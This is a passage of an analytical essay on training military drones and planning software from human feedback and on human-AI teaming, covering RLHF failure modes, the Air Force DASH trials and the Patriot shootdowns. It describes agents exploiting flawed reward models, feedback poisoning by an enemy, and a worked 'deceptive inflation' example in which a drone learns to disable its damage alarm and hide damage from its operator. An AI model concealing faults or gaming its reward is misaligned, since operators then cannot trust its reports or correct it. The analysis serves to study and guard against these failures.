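Supporters of learning from preferences can answer that rules only exclude behavior. A drone that never takes off can obey every rule and still be useless. As Kazantzidis and colleagues point out, most research on safe reinforcement learning assumes that someone has already written a good reward and only needs to add limits to it. Many military tasks have no such reward. Someone also has to think of each rule in advance, and compliance with it has to be measurable. Compliance with "don't frighten the villagers" can't be measured, but villagers could probably say which of two flights frightened them less.

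Rules can also conflict. If a drone has to stay 200 m from every building and outside a jammed area, a town may leave it no route. Someone then has to decide which rule gives way, and asking experienced people to compare options is a reasonable way to find out what they would do. This works for rules the army made for its own convenience, but not for the ban on attacking civilians, which soldiers have no authority to set aside however consistently they answer. Some legal duties, such as weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, still need a person's judgement because they are neither measurable limits nor matters of taste.

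The most defensible arrangement is for law and commanders' orders to set the limits, a panel's comparisons to train the default behaviour, and the operator to adjust what remains, such as how high the drone hovers or which side of the ridge it prefers. Operators' answers can also help improve the limits. If several crews keep rejecting clips in which the drone follows a certain track, engineers should ask them why before training on the answers. They may learn that ambulances use the track, which calls for a rule for every drone in the area.

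## How human feedback goes wrong and what can be repaired

Even when an army asks the right people, their answers can mislead the agent. Some errors are random, as when a sergeant presses the wrong button or glances away, and these mostly cancel out with enough answers. If 60% of soldiers prefer the northern route, an estimate of that share from 100 answers will typically be off by about five percentage points, and an estimate from 10,000 answers by about half a point.

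Other errors bias the answers in the same direction, so collecting more answers doesn't correct them. If the camera angle hides a cliff on the northern route, 10,000 answers will give a very precise estimate, but only of what soldiers choose when they can't see the cliff.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) catalogued many such failures in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly with language models in mind. They call a problem tractable if better ways of collecting and using feedback could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would require another method.

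### Standards that move

A trainer may praise a drone for exploring early in a session and mark it down for the same behaviour later. *Pref-GUIDE* looked for such shifts in the scores that 50 people had given while training agents for the earlier GUIDE study. It used software to find short recordings that looked alike but came from different points in a session. The scores for this near-identical behaviour were often very different. The pattern was clear in the two maze games and weaker in bowling.

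This doesn't quite prove that people's standards drifted. Each recording held only three camera images, and the trainer had seen everything that came before them. She may have scored an empty corridor well the first time and badly the second because the agent had already searched it by then.

Either way, the scores are a problem for a reward model trained to reproduce them. If the same move got 0.6 early on and 0.1 later, the model will predict about 0.35, which matches neither score.

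*Pref-GUIDE* therefore throws away the scores and keeps only comparisons between moments close together in time. The software takes ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and compares all 45 pairs. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a difference of less than 0.1 (5% of the range) counts as a tie. The software then moves along by one score and repeats the process. A ten-minute session has 1,200 scores and yields 10,755 different comparisons, so the method also gets much more data from each trainer.

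Comparing scores given close together in time removes the effect of changes in a trainer's strictness. If she gives two moves 0.6 and 0.3 early in the session, then 0.1 and −0.2 near the end, her scores have dropped by half a point, but the first move still scores higher both times. A change in her preferences is harder to remove. If she prefers exploring to heading for the door in minute one, and the reverse in minute nine, the comparisons contradict each other and the model has to average them.

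The researchers tested the method by letting agents keep practising after the trainers had left, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 in the mazes. The method beat GUIDE's own reward model in all three games when it used feedback from the 15 people who had done best on GUIDE's cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the maze where the agent hunts for treasure. Comparing a distracted person's scores with each other presumably doesn't remove the errors caused by distraction.

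The repair for that problem is a vote among the reward models, one per trainer. Each model compares every pair of recordings, and the share of votes becomes the label. If 40 of the 50 models rate one recording higher, the final model learns an 80% preference for it. Voting beat GUIDE in all three games with either group of trainers, and in the mazes it also beat a reward that experts had written by hand. In bowling, though, training one model on everybody's data worked better than voting.

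Voting with all 50 people did about as well as voting with the best 15, so an army with plenty of trainers might not need to select them by aptitude. A tank crew has at most four voters. It could also use models that other soldiers trained at a base, but those models would not have been trained on the decoys the crew saw that morning.

Outside games, the evidence for drift is mixed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 participants rated the same research idea twice. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, but despite the paper's title, the change was not statistically significant. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found clearer instability when they asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Over three to five sessions, people changed their answer to the same question 6–20% of the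 time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

Some of those people had started to consider fewer facts about each patient, while others' choices seemed to vary at random. As Keswani and colleagues point out, an agent should follow someone who has reconsidered and ignore someone who is tired, but the choices alone don't show which has happened. Collecting more choices won't help, so somebody has to ask the person.

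A simple way to check whether a trainer's scoring has changed is to start each lesson with a few clips she has judged before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and regular audits for this reason. If she now scores every clip 0.3 lower, software can correct for it, but if she ranks them in the opposite order, an engineer should find out why.

People's standards can also change for good reasons. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compared videos of a robot folding shorts. They mostly judged the fold itself at first, then paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment as the robot improved. They had to name the criterion for each judgement, so researchers could see this change without having to guess at it from the scores.

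### What the trainer can't see

Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while its trainers watched on a flat screen. It instead learned to move between the object and the camera, because on the screen this looked the same as grasping.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when to expect this. They assume that a trainer sees only part of what the agent did, fills in the rest from her own beliefs, and rewards what she thinks happened. An agent that learns from her then maximises how good its behaviour looks to her.

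Suppose a drone can cross a ridge that blocks its operator's view. Half the time it finds a usable route, worth 6 points. Half the time it damages a rotor, which costs 5 points if its alarm goes off, and 7 if the alarm is disabled and nobody repairs the damage. The drone reports a usable route either way. The true averages are

- alarm on: 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5
- alarm off: 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 7 = −0.5

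If the operator hears nothing, she can't tell whether the drone is damaged or never crossed the ridge, which would be worth 0. Say she puts the chance of hidden damage at p. To her, the policy with the alarm off appears to be worth

0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 7p = 3 − 3.5p

At p = 0.2, this equals 2.3, so her feedback teaches the drone to disable its alarm. Her feedback stops teaching this only if she suspects damage more than about 71% of the time when she hears nothing. This happens even if the drone has no intention to mislead her, because policies that hide damage get better feedback.

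Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which an agent wastes effort on looking good. A drone might transmit video constantly to prove that it is searching, draining its battery and giving away its position. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the trainer, an agent that learns the wrong policy in this way must show at least one of these faults compared with the best policy. The proof already assumes unlimited feedback, so collecting more would not solve the problem.

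One repair is to build the trainer's limited view into the software, so that it treats her answer as a judgement about what she saw. In four small simulated tests, ordinary learning never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction requires knowing what the trainer would assume when she sees nothing, which differs between people. It also can't separate outcomes that look identical to her. If a successful flight looks the same with the alarm on or off, no amount of feedback will show which she would prefer.

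Showing the trainer more seems easier with a drone. A crew could check the rotors after landing, before anyone scores the flight, or have a second drone film some of the flights. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few labour-intensive judgements based on full information with many quicker ones. That is feasible at a training ground, but much less so when the drone is beyond the ridge and the link is poor.

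### Practising against a flawed reward

Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that the reward model scores highest, so it tends to find the model's mistakes. Suppose 100 routes are all worth 5 points, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The top route will score about 7.5. With 10,000 routes, the top one will score about 8.9, although it is still worth 5. If a few routes are dangerous and one of them has a score that is far too high, a thorough search will find it.

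*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent's score from its reward model kept rising after its score from a larger, more trusted model had begun to fall. Anyone watching only the first score would have thought training was going well. Casper and colleagues cite research in which more capable agents were more likely to exploit their rewards, so a reward model that is adequate for today's drone may not be for a more capable one.

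The usual repair is to penalise the agent for departing from a starting policy that people already trust. For two possible actions, the ideal result is

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model wrongly favours flying low by 0.12 points. With λ = 1, the odds of flying low rise by 13%. With λ = 0.1 they more than triple, and with λ = 0.05 they go up elevenfold. A strong penalty therefore keeps small errors small. But the formula works the same way on correct scores, so a strong penalty also stops the agent from learning much of what its trainers got right.

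Another repair is to collect fresh feedback as the agent's behaviour changes. Casper and colleagues note that collecting it too rarely lets the agent drift into situations where the reward model is unreliable, while collecting it too often wastes much of the feedback. Engineers can also train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

Feedback on recent behavior can also miss mistakes. If the model underrates a quiet route along a stream, the agent stops flying it and the route disappears from the clips, so the trainer can't correct the mistake. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) partly addresses this by showing people some recent attempts that the model rates highly and some that it rates lower. Including some old clips as well would be a sensible precaution.

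### Big cubes and red cubes

A reward model can also learn the wrong criterion when every answer it learns from is correct. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates this problem with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red during training, but the model then had to judge attempts in which the larger cube was blue.

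A model that learned from camera images and plain comparisons judged 83% of pairs correctly with the original colours. With the colours swapped, it judged 17% correctly, far worse than guessing, because it had mostly learned to prefer red.

The repair is to have people say why they preferred one attempt, such as "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a direction in the mathematical space the software uses to describe the attempts. The software splits each description into a part that lies along this direction and a part that doesn't, and trains the reward model to predict the preference from the first part alone. With reasons, accuracy on the swapped cubes rose to 71% after training on two tasks and 96% after training on four.

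Training on a variety of tasks helped even without reasons. In two of the four tasks the larger cube was blue, and a model trained on plain comparisons from all four got 53% right on the swapped picking task. In a version that used data about the objects instead of images, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely improved the models without reasons, while the one with reasons reached 91%. Accuracy was still 78% when people gave reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, against 54% for a model with none. But in one task, pulling the larger cube, the method lowered accuracy slightly, from 91% to 86%.

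These results are promising, but they have a major limitation. A program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and none of the reasons were false, whereas soldiers will sometimes give false ones.

Suppose a crew rejects 20 decoys, all filmed in a field at noon. Comparisons without reasons might teach the drone to ignore anything in a field at noon. If the crew adds "because the roof is square", the drone should learn to use the shape of the roof instead. But a square roof isn't what makes something a decoy. The crew's reason identifies the feature they were looking at, which can also be incidental. Footage of square-roofed vehicles that turned out to be real would help more, if the crew had any.

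### Tired trainers

Nobody seems to have measured how well soldiers score or correct a learning agent when they are exhausted or under fire, but military research on sleep loss gives reason to worry. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites a survey of 679 soldiers in Afghanistan that linked too little sleep to accidents, mistakes and poor judgement, and a review in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep loss to riskier decisions. If a tired soldier is more willing to take risks, she may also give higher marks to a drone that takes them.

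People differ a good deal in how they cope with stress. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* tested soldiers over 48 hours of physical work with little sleep or food. Some got better at adapting their tactical decisions, and they tended to be fitter and more resilient to begin with. Few studies have looked at how this kind of stress affects tactical decisions, according to the paper.

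The closest evidence on feedback comes from an office task, labelling the sentiment of texts. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people did this in batches. By the sixth or seventh batch, their runs of identical labels averaged 1.7 to 1.9 labels instead of about 1.5. Their agreement fell fastest in the batches where two of them had begun to give the same label five or more times in a row. Software could detect such runs in a trainer's feedback, although a drone that flies steadily for a minute may deserve the same score throughout.

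Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain why fatigue can be worse than ordinary noise. Their formula is

average preference = p + f × δ

where p is the share of people who would choose an option when rested, f is the fraction of answers that come from people under strain, and δ is how much strain changes the share. Suppose half of rested soldiers want the drone to hover close by, and tiredness raises this to 65% because a nearby drone takes less attention. If a fifth of the answers come from tired soldiers, the result is 53%. That small shift corresponds to a score gap of 0.12, the same error that a weak penalty turned into an elevenfold change in the drone's behaviour. If the whole platoon has been awake for 30 hours, the result is 65%, however many times anyone asks.

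Strain that people share also makes their answers less informative. By the standard formula for clustered surveys, 30 soldiers whose answers have a correlation of 0.1 are worth only

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 8

independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that their own numbers are illustrative and that the size of the effect in real preference data is unknown. The logic holds anyway, and it exposes a limit of voting. A vote can overrule one exhausted trainer, but it can't correct an exhausted platoon.

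Sleep is the obvious repair, but the 2026 experiment *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* suggests that a short sleep is only a partial one. Food seems to matter less. *Understanding stressors in combination* cites survival training in which going without sleep harmed thinking more than going without food. Lessons that aren't urgent can wait until the crew has rested, or go to another unit. For urgent ones, letting crews tighten limits at once but loosen them only after testing would also guard against an overconfident answer at 4 a.m.

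### An enemy in the lesson

An enemy can corrupt human feedback by faking what the trainer sees, for example with a decoy, so that the trainer gives an honest answer about something false. The enemy can also falsify answers about a real scene, either by tampering with the feedback or through a trainer who works for them.

In 2023 Casper and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how feasible it would be to corrupt human feedback, and called for more research. They noted that a similar attack on another stage of language-model training had succeeded with very few examples, so field teaching may be vulnerable too.

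The harm from false answers depends on where they fall. Suppose 90% of honest trainers would prefer one behaviour. If a tenth of all answers, scattered at random, are reversed, the share favouring that behaviour falls to 82%, and the model will still learn the preference, though less strongly. But if the false answers all concern a rare situation with only a dozen honest answers, they can reverse what the model learns about it while hardly changing its average accuracy. A good overall test score is therefore weak evidence that nobody has interfered.

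Voting should limit the damage from a dishonest trainer, who with one of 50 equal votes can move a label by only two percentage points. But *Pref-GUIDE*'s trainers were inconsistent, not hostile, and voting gives no protection against a decoy that fools everyone. To detect such a decoy, the crew needs other evidence, such as thermal images or a report from a patrol that inspects it up close. To guard against tampering, an army can test every new policy on a private set of situations where it already knows the right answer. It can also record who taught what, so that engineers can remove one person's lessons.

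A policy can fail even when the feedback it learned from is clean. Casper and colleagues point out that policies trained on a perfect reward, including some that play games better than any human, can fail badly against an opponent designed to beat them. Engineers have to look for those weaknesses by attacking the policy themselves.

### After the link fails

When jamming cuts off the human trainer, a reward model can take over giving feedback, and *Pref-GUIDE*'s agents did very well in the mazes with this approach. But the mazes worked the same way after the trainers left, whereas an enemy would try to change the conditions the agents face.

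Losing the link also removes the best way to notice that something has gone wrong. Casper and colleagues observe that without fresh judgements of the agent's current behaviour, it is hard to detect that the agent has started to exploit its reward. Disagreement among several reward models gives some warning, and a vehicle can compute it without the link, but it isn't reliable. If every model learned from footage of the same valley before the decoys arrived, they can all agree on the wrong answer.

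Another AI model could judge the agent's behaviour in place of the trainer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists control tasks where this has worked with no human involvement. An AI judge doesn't get tired, and a small one might fit on a vehicle. But in three experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Those experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are probably too pessimistic now. Even a better model, though, would still judge by the old plan if the commander changed it after the link went down.

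It is safer for the vehicle to keep using its last tested policy while it trains a copy. When the link returns, the operator watches a few clips in which the two policies behave differently, and engineers test the copy before anyone relies on it. The vehicle doesn't adapt in the meantime, and it needs spare computing power, but an hour of bad training wastes only electricity and doesn't change how the vehicle behaves.

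### What has eased since 2023

Some of the problems in the catalogue have become easier, at least in simulation. Casper and colleagues listed among the fundamental problems both preferences that change over time and reward models that draw the wrong lesson from correct answers. Comparing neighbouring moments now deals with part of the first problem, and stated reasons reduce the second. This roughly matches their view that better methods could alleviate fundamental problems without solving them.

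A trainer's partial view has turned out to be a harder problem than Casper and colleagues' label, "tractable", suggests. The problem is tractable if someone can show the trainer what she missed. Otherwise, Lang and colleagues' proof applies.

| Failure | Label in 2023 | Does more of the same feedback help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless slips | Tractable | Yes | Voting |
| Drifting standards | Fundamental | Only if the drift is random | Local comparisons, repeated clips, asking why |
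| Partial view | Tractable | No | More cameras, inspection after the flight |
| Exploited reward model | Fundamental | Only if it covers the agent's current behaviour | A penalty for departing from a trusted policy |
| Incidental features | Fundamental | Hardly | Reasons, more varied examples |
| Shared fatigue | Tractable | No | Sleep, trainers from another unit |
| Corrupted answers | Tractable | If the false answers are few and scattered | Trusted tests, records of who taught what |
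| Changed conditions without a link | Fundamental | None is available | Stop learning, or train a copy |
| Tasks too hard to judge | Fundamental | No | Measured outcomes, written limits |

The last row may matter most for command posts. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. An officer comparing two AI-written plans for a brigade attack has a harder job and less time. She can say which plan looks better, and a planning agent that learns from her will write plans that look better to officers. To find out which plan is better, the army has to run both, in a simulator that engineers have checked or in an exercise against people who are trying to win.

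## Team performance and over-reliance in experiments and in combat

An army can test a human-agent team by comparing its performance with that of a person and an agent each doing the same job alone. Most experiments leave out the agent working alone, so they show whether the team does better than the person but not whether it does better than the agent.

### Does the pair beat the better partner?

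Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, and the participants included doctors, students and online workers. On average, the human-AI pair did worse than whichever partner had done better alone.

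They measured the gap with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (pair's average score − comparison's average score) / typical spread of scores

Across 370 results, human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the person alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen score from a pair beats one from the better partner about 44% of the time and one from the person alone about 67% of the time.

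The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the person was better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding the person made things worse (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate this. The last column is a rough ceiling, which assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one of them right |
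|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, a human-AI pair that always knew which partner's answer to use could easily have beaten either partner alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. People who do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

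A human in the loop may be a poor safeguard when the software is better at the task than the human. A scout who has better information about the local tracks than her drone has will probably improve its choice of route, but an officer reviewing a plan she couldn't have written herself may make it worse. Officers are more likely to be in that position as the software improves.

Pairs also did worse than the better partner alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but slightly better when creating something open-ended, such as a text or picture (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, though the gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be chance. Approving a target is a choice from fixed options, and drafting a plan is closer to a creative task.

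This comparison is open to reasonable objections. Researchers know which partner was better only after measuring both, whereas an army with a new drone has to guess. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither partner can do alone. Finally, the results varied widely, and about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

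### Later evidence

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction in experiments from 2022 and 2023, a possible sign that pairs were improving. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated follow-up from the same research group, makes improvement seem less likely, with a gap of −0.35 across 171 results. The two analyses' confidence intervals overlap, so pairs haven't clearly got worse, but newer AI hasn't closed the gap either.

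*AutoAnalysis* also has 1,955 results comparing human-AI pairs with people alone, where the pairs did better (g = 0.53). Only about 9% of its results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the people improved on what the AI would have done by itself.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In many experiments, participants never found out whether their answers were right, so they had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The reanalysis found that explanations from the AI helped mainly when people also got this feedback. Soldiers can get it in exercises, where an umpire can tell them what a target actually was. They get much less when they use a one-way attack drone, because its camera is destroyed in the attack.

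A 2021 experiment cited in *Confirmation bias* tested a common argument for keeping people involved, that they cope better when conditions change. On three difficult tasks with examples unlike those the AI had trained on, human-AI pairs did not beat the AI alone. Three tasks are too few to settle the question, and an enemy trying to fool the software may produce stranger cases than the researchers did, but the argument still lacks the evidence it needs.

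Better mutual understanding may not be enough to improve a team's performance. In the search-and-rescue experiment that *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* cites, people came to understand the robot better, but the team didn't necessarily perform better. A rescuer might learn, for example, that her robot always hesitates at doorways, but she would still have to wait for it at each one.

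### Five drones defending an airport

The experiment closest to a battlefield version of this comparison is a simulation. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) had five drones defend an airport from one intruder. The drones won if any of them got within ten metres of the intruder and disabled it before it entered the restricted zone. Radar had a 5% chance of missing the intruder each second, and each drone saw only part of the scene.

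Thirty people agreed to take part, and 11 finished. About 80% had no experience of controlling drones or of defence strategy. They played 30 to 40 rounds, steering the drones by clicking on a map to set waypoints. In the harder of two scenarios, where the intruder's route was less predictable, they won 64% of the time. A simple program that chased or cut off the intruder won 53%, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with no human teaching, won about 80%.

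The participants then played another 30 to 40 rounds in which a trained agent flew the drones and they stepped in to correct it. Islam and colleagues used 500 recordings of wins from these rounds to train a new agent. The new agent passed 80% after 1,000 practice rounds and performed about 10% better than the untaught agent, which needed 5,000 or more rounds to pass 80%.

Islam and colleagues conclude that human-AI collaboration beat both people and agents working alone. But the 10% gain was achieved by an agent that had learned from people's corrections and then defended the airport by itself. This is evidence that people are useful as trainers, but not that a person should stay at the controls once the agent has learned. Someone who wants machines to act without an operator could cite the same result.

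The corrections taught the agent more than an equal number of full demonstrations did. One likely reason is that the corrected flights were more varied. They passed through 2,761 more distinct points in the airspace than the human demonstrations did, and 4,116 more than recordings of a trained agent. This fits the landing-drone experiment, where corrections supplied examples that good pilots rarely produce.

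When participants worked with the agent live, they reported less mental effort, time pressure and frustration than when they controlled everything, and they rated their own performance higher. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone did the full-control rounds first. The 19 people who didn't finish might also have given less favorable ratings. The test had only one intruder and perfect communications, which made the task easier for both the people and the agents.

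### The Air Force's planning contests

Since 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) with serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Typically, six companies and an Air Force team spend two weeks writing software for one part of that job. In the first trial, staff made decisions seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

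The second trial, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for each target. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the software, so they can't show whether the people add anything. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an Air Force press release by Henley, reports recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options as crews produced alone, and similar accuracy. One program's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

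Two officers gave different figures for how much faster the software was than people. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said the software took eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, which would make the software 120 times faster. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, said it was 16 times faster. They may have been timing different things. Claude also warned that not all of the plans were workable. For example, he said the software could overlook cloud cover and match a heat-seeking weapon to a target beneath it.

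Two of the companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. To read all of one program's solutions in that hour, a crew would have to get through 100 a minute. The software ranked its solutions, so the crew could look at just the top few. But most of the decision would then depend on the ranking, and the crew would miss a better plan ranked 40th.

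The third trial, in autumn 2025, compared software with American, Canadian and British personnel in drawing up whole courses of action. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best program took less than a minute and 97% of its plans were workable, compared with about 19 minutes and 48% for people.

The humans' poor results look somewhat less bad given how the experiment was run. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put the participants under stress. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of background, and people forgot parts of it. The company with the best program had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. The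 comparison is also between the best of several programs and typical human performance. The Air Force, which runs the project and wants the tools, judged the plans itself.

Even with those caveats, the software outscored the battle managers by a wide margin, 97% to 48%. In the 2024 meta-analysis, adding a person tended to make the AI's results worse in that situation. The Air Force hasn't published a score for people and software working together on those plans. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

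A reviewer can be worth having even if she lowers average accuracy. Suppose the software writes 100 plans, 97 of them workable, and the reviewer rejects two of the three bad plans but also about ten good ones. The number of errors rises from three to about 11. The army should still want her if rejecting a good plan causes only a minute's delay and carrying out a bad one kills an aircrew, but not if that delay lets a missile through. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis can't show whether a reviewer is worth having, because an accuracy score counts harmless and fatal errors equally.

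In May 2026, a larger trial joined three kinds of tool into one process. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), a captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, with developers sitting behind them and changing the software at their request. The personnel both used and evaluated the software. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*).

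The Air Force ran another trial in July 2026, with baseline runs and runs that used the companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* says that software measured both in real time, but gives no results. Researchers from the Air Force's human-performance wing have collected data on workload and teamwork since at least the second trial, so the Air Force may know how often a crew accepted an unworkable plan. That rate would be the most useful number to publish, because it would show whether serving officers catch the software's mistakes or pass them on.

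### Pilots who trust too little

Operators can also trust an AI too little and lose the help of a good system. The War Zone reports that in DARPA tests several years ago, at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because he was convinced that it would endanger him.

DARPA's air-combat programme, Air Combat Evolution, set out to measure this kind of trust. In 2020 an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, though it had perfect information about where his aircraft was. DARPA then needed to know whether a pilot would let such an agent fly while he managed the wider battle. In one set of tests, a pilot sat in the back of a small jet and worked on a battle-management task on a screen while sensors tracked his physical responses and gaze. The agent appeared to be flying the aircraft, but a safety pilot in the front seat was carrying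 out its commands by hand. The more often the pilot in the back looked up to check on the aircraft, the less he presumably trusted the agent.

Tracking how often a pilot glances out of the window is a better measure of trust than a questionnaire, because a pilot can say he trusts a machine and still keep checking. But it doesn't show whether his trust is justified. A pilot who never looks up may have a reliable agent, or he may be failing to notice that he is about to crash. To tell the difference, researchers would need to vary the agent's reliability and see whether pilots looked up more often when it was less reliable. DARPA's 2021 account of the tests explained the method but gave no such result.

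In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. The safety pilots on board could take over at any time but, according to the Air Force, never had to during the dogfights. This is a real achievement for the software but only weak evidence about trust, because the safety pilots' whole job was to watch the agent, while a pilot managing a battle would have to focus mainly on the battle.

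### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, three allied airmen died after people placed too much trust in Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles. Patriot didn't learn, so these cases are about people authorising a system's actions rather than teaching it.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both of its crew. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent the standard electronic identification query, got no reply, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

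The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, blamed a combination of failures. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably broken down without its crew knowing. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types found around the world, and would have been much tighter if based on what Iraq actually had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had also learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had held fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

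On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The order was not meant as permission to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. A human was nominally on the loop, but the people involved had lost track of which actions were theirs and which were the machine's.

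A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, came to similar conclusions in 2005. It criticised the identification equipment and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. Such a design makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If every sortie passed a Patriot battery and the software misclassified just one in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false missiles. Operators in those conditions had good reason to doubt a missile symbol, despite their training. The board recommended more operator involvement.

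John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the Patriot missile system for decades, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that putting a person back in the loop is not enough, because people are poor at watching a system that nearly always works and then stepping in within seconds. He also criticises training based on routine drills, which teaches crews to follow the procedure quickly but not to recognise when it is wrong.

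### Why people stop checking

In an experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among those who knew more.

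If the same is true of soldiers, a half-day introduction to AI could leave them worse off than none. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who choose to learn a little may differ from others in ways that also affect how they treat advice. The participants also didn't face the consequences of shooting down an aircraft. The task did test for a relevant kind of mistake, since the Patriot crews had roughly the same task.

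Army research suggests that what an agent displays affects how much people over-rely on it. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had people supervise a simulated convoy while an agent suggested changes to its route, some of them bad. When people could see little else about their surroundings, showing them the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically. But complacency rose again when the researchers added ambiguous information. People seem to have left the decision to the agent when they couldn't interpret the added details.

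People also pay less attention to automation that performs consistently. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. The result shows that people can catch far more errors than they normally do if they have a reason to look.

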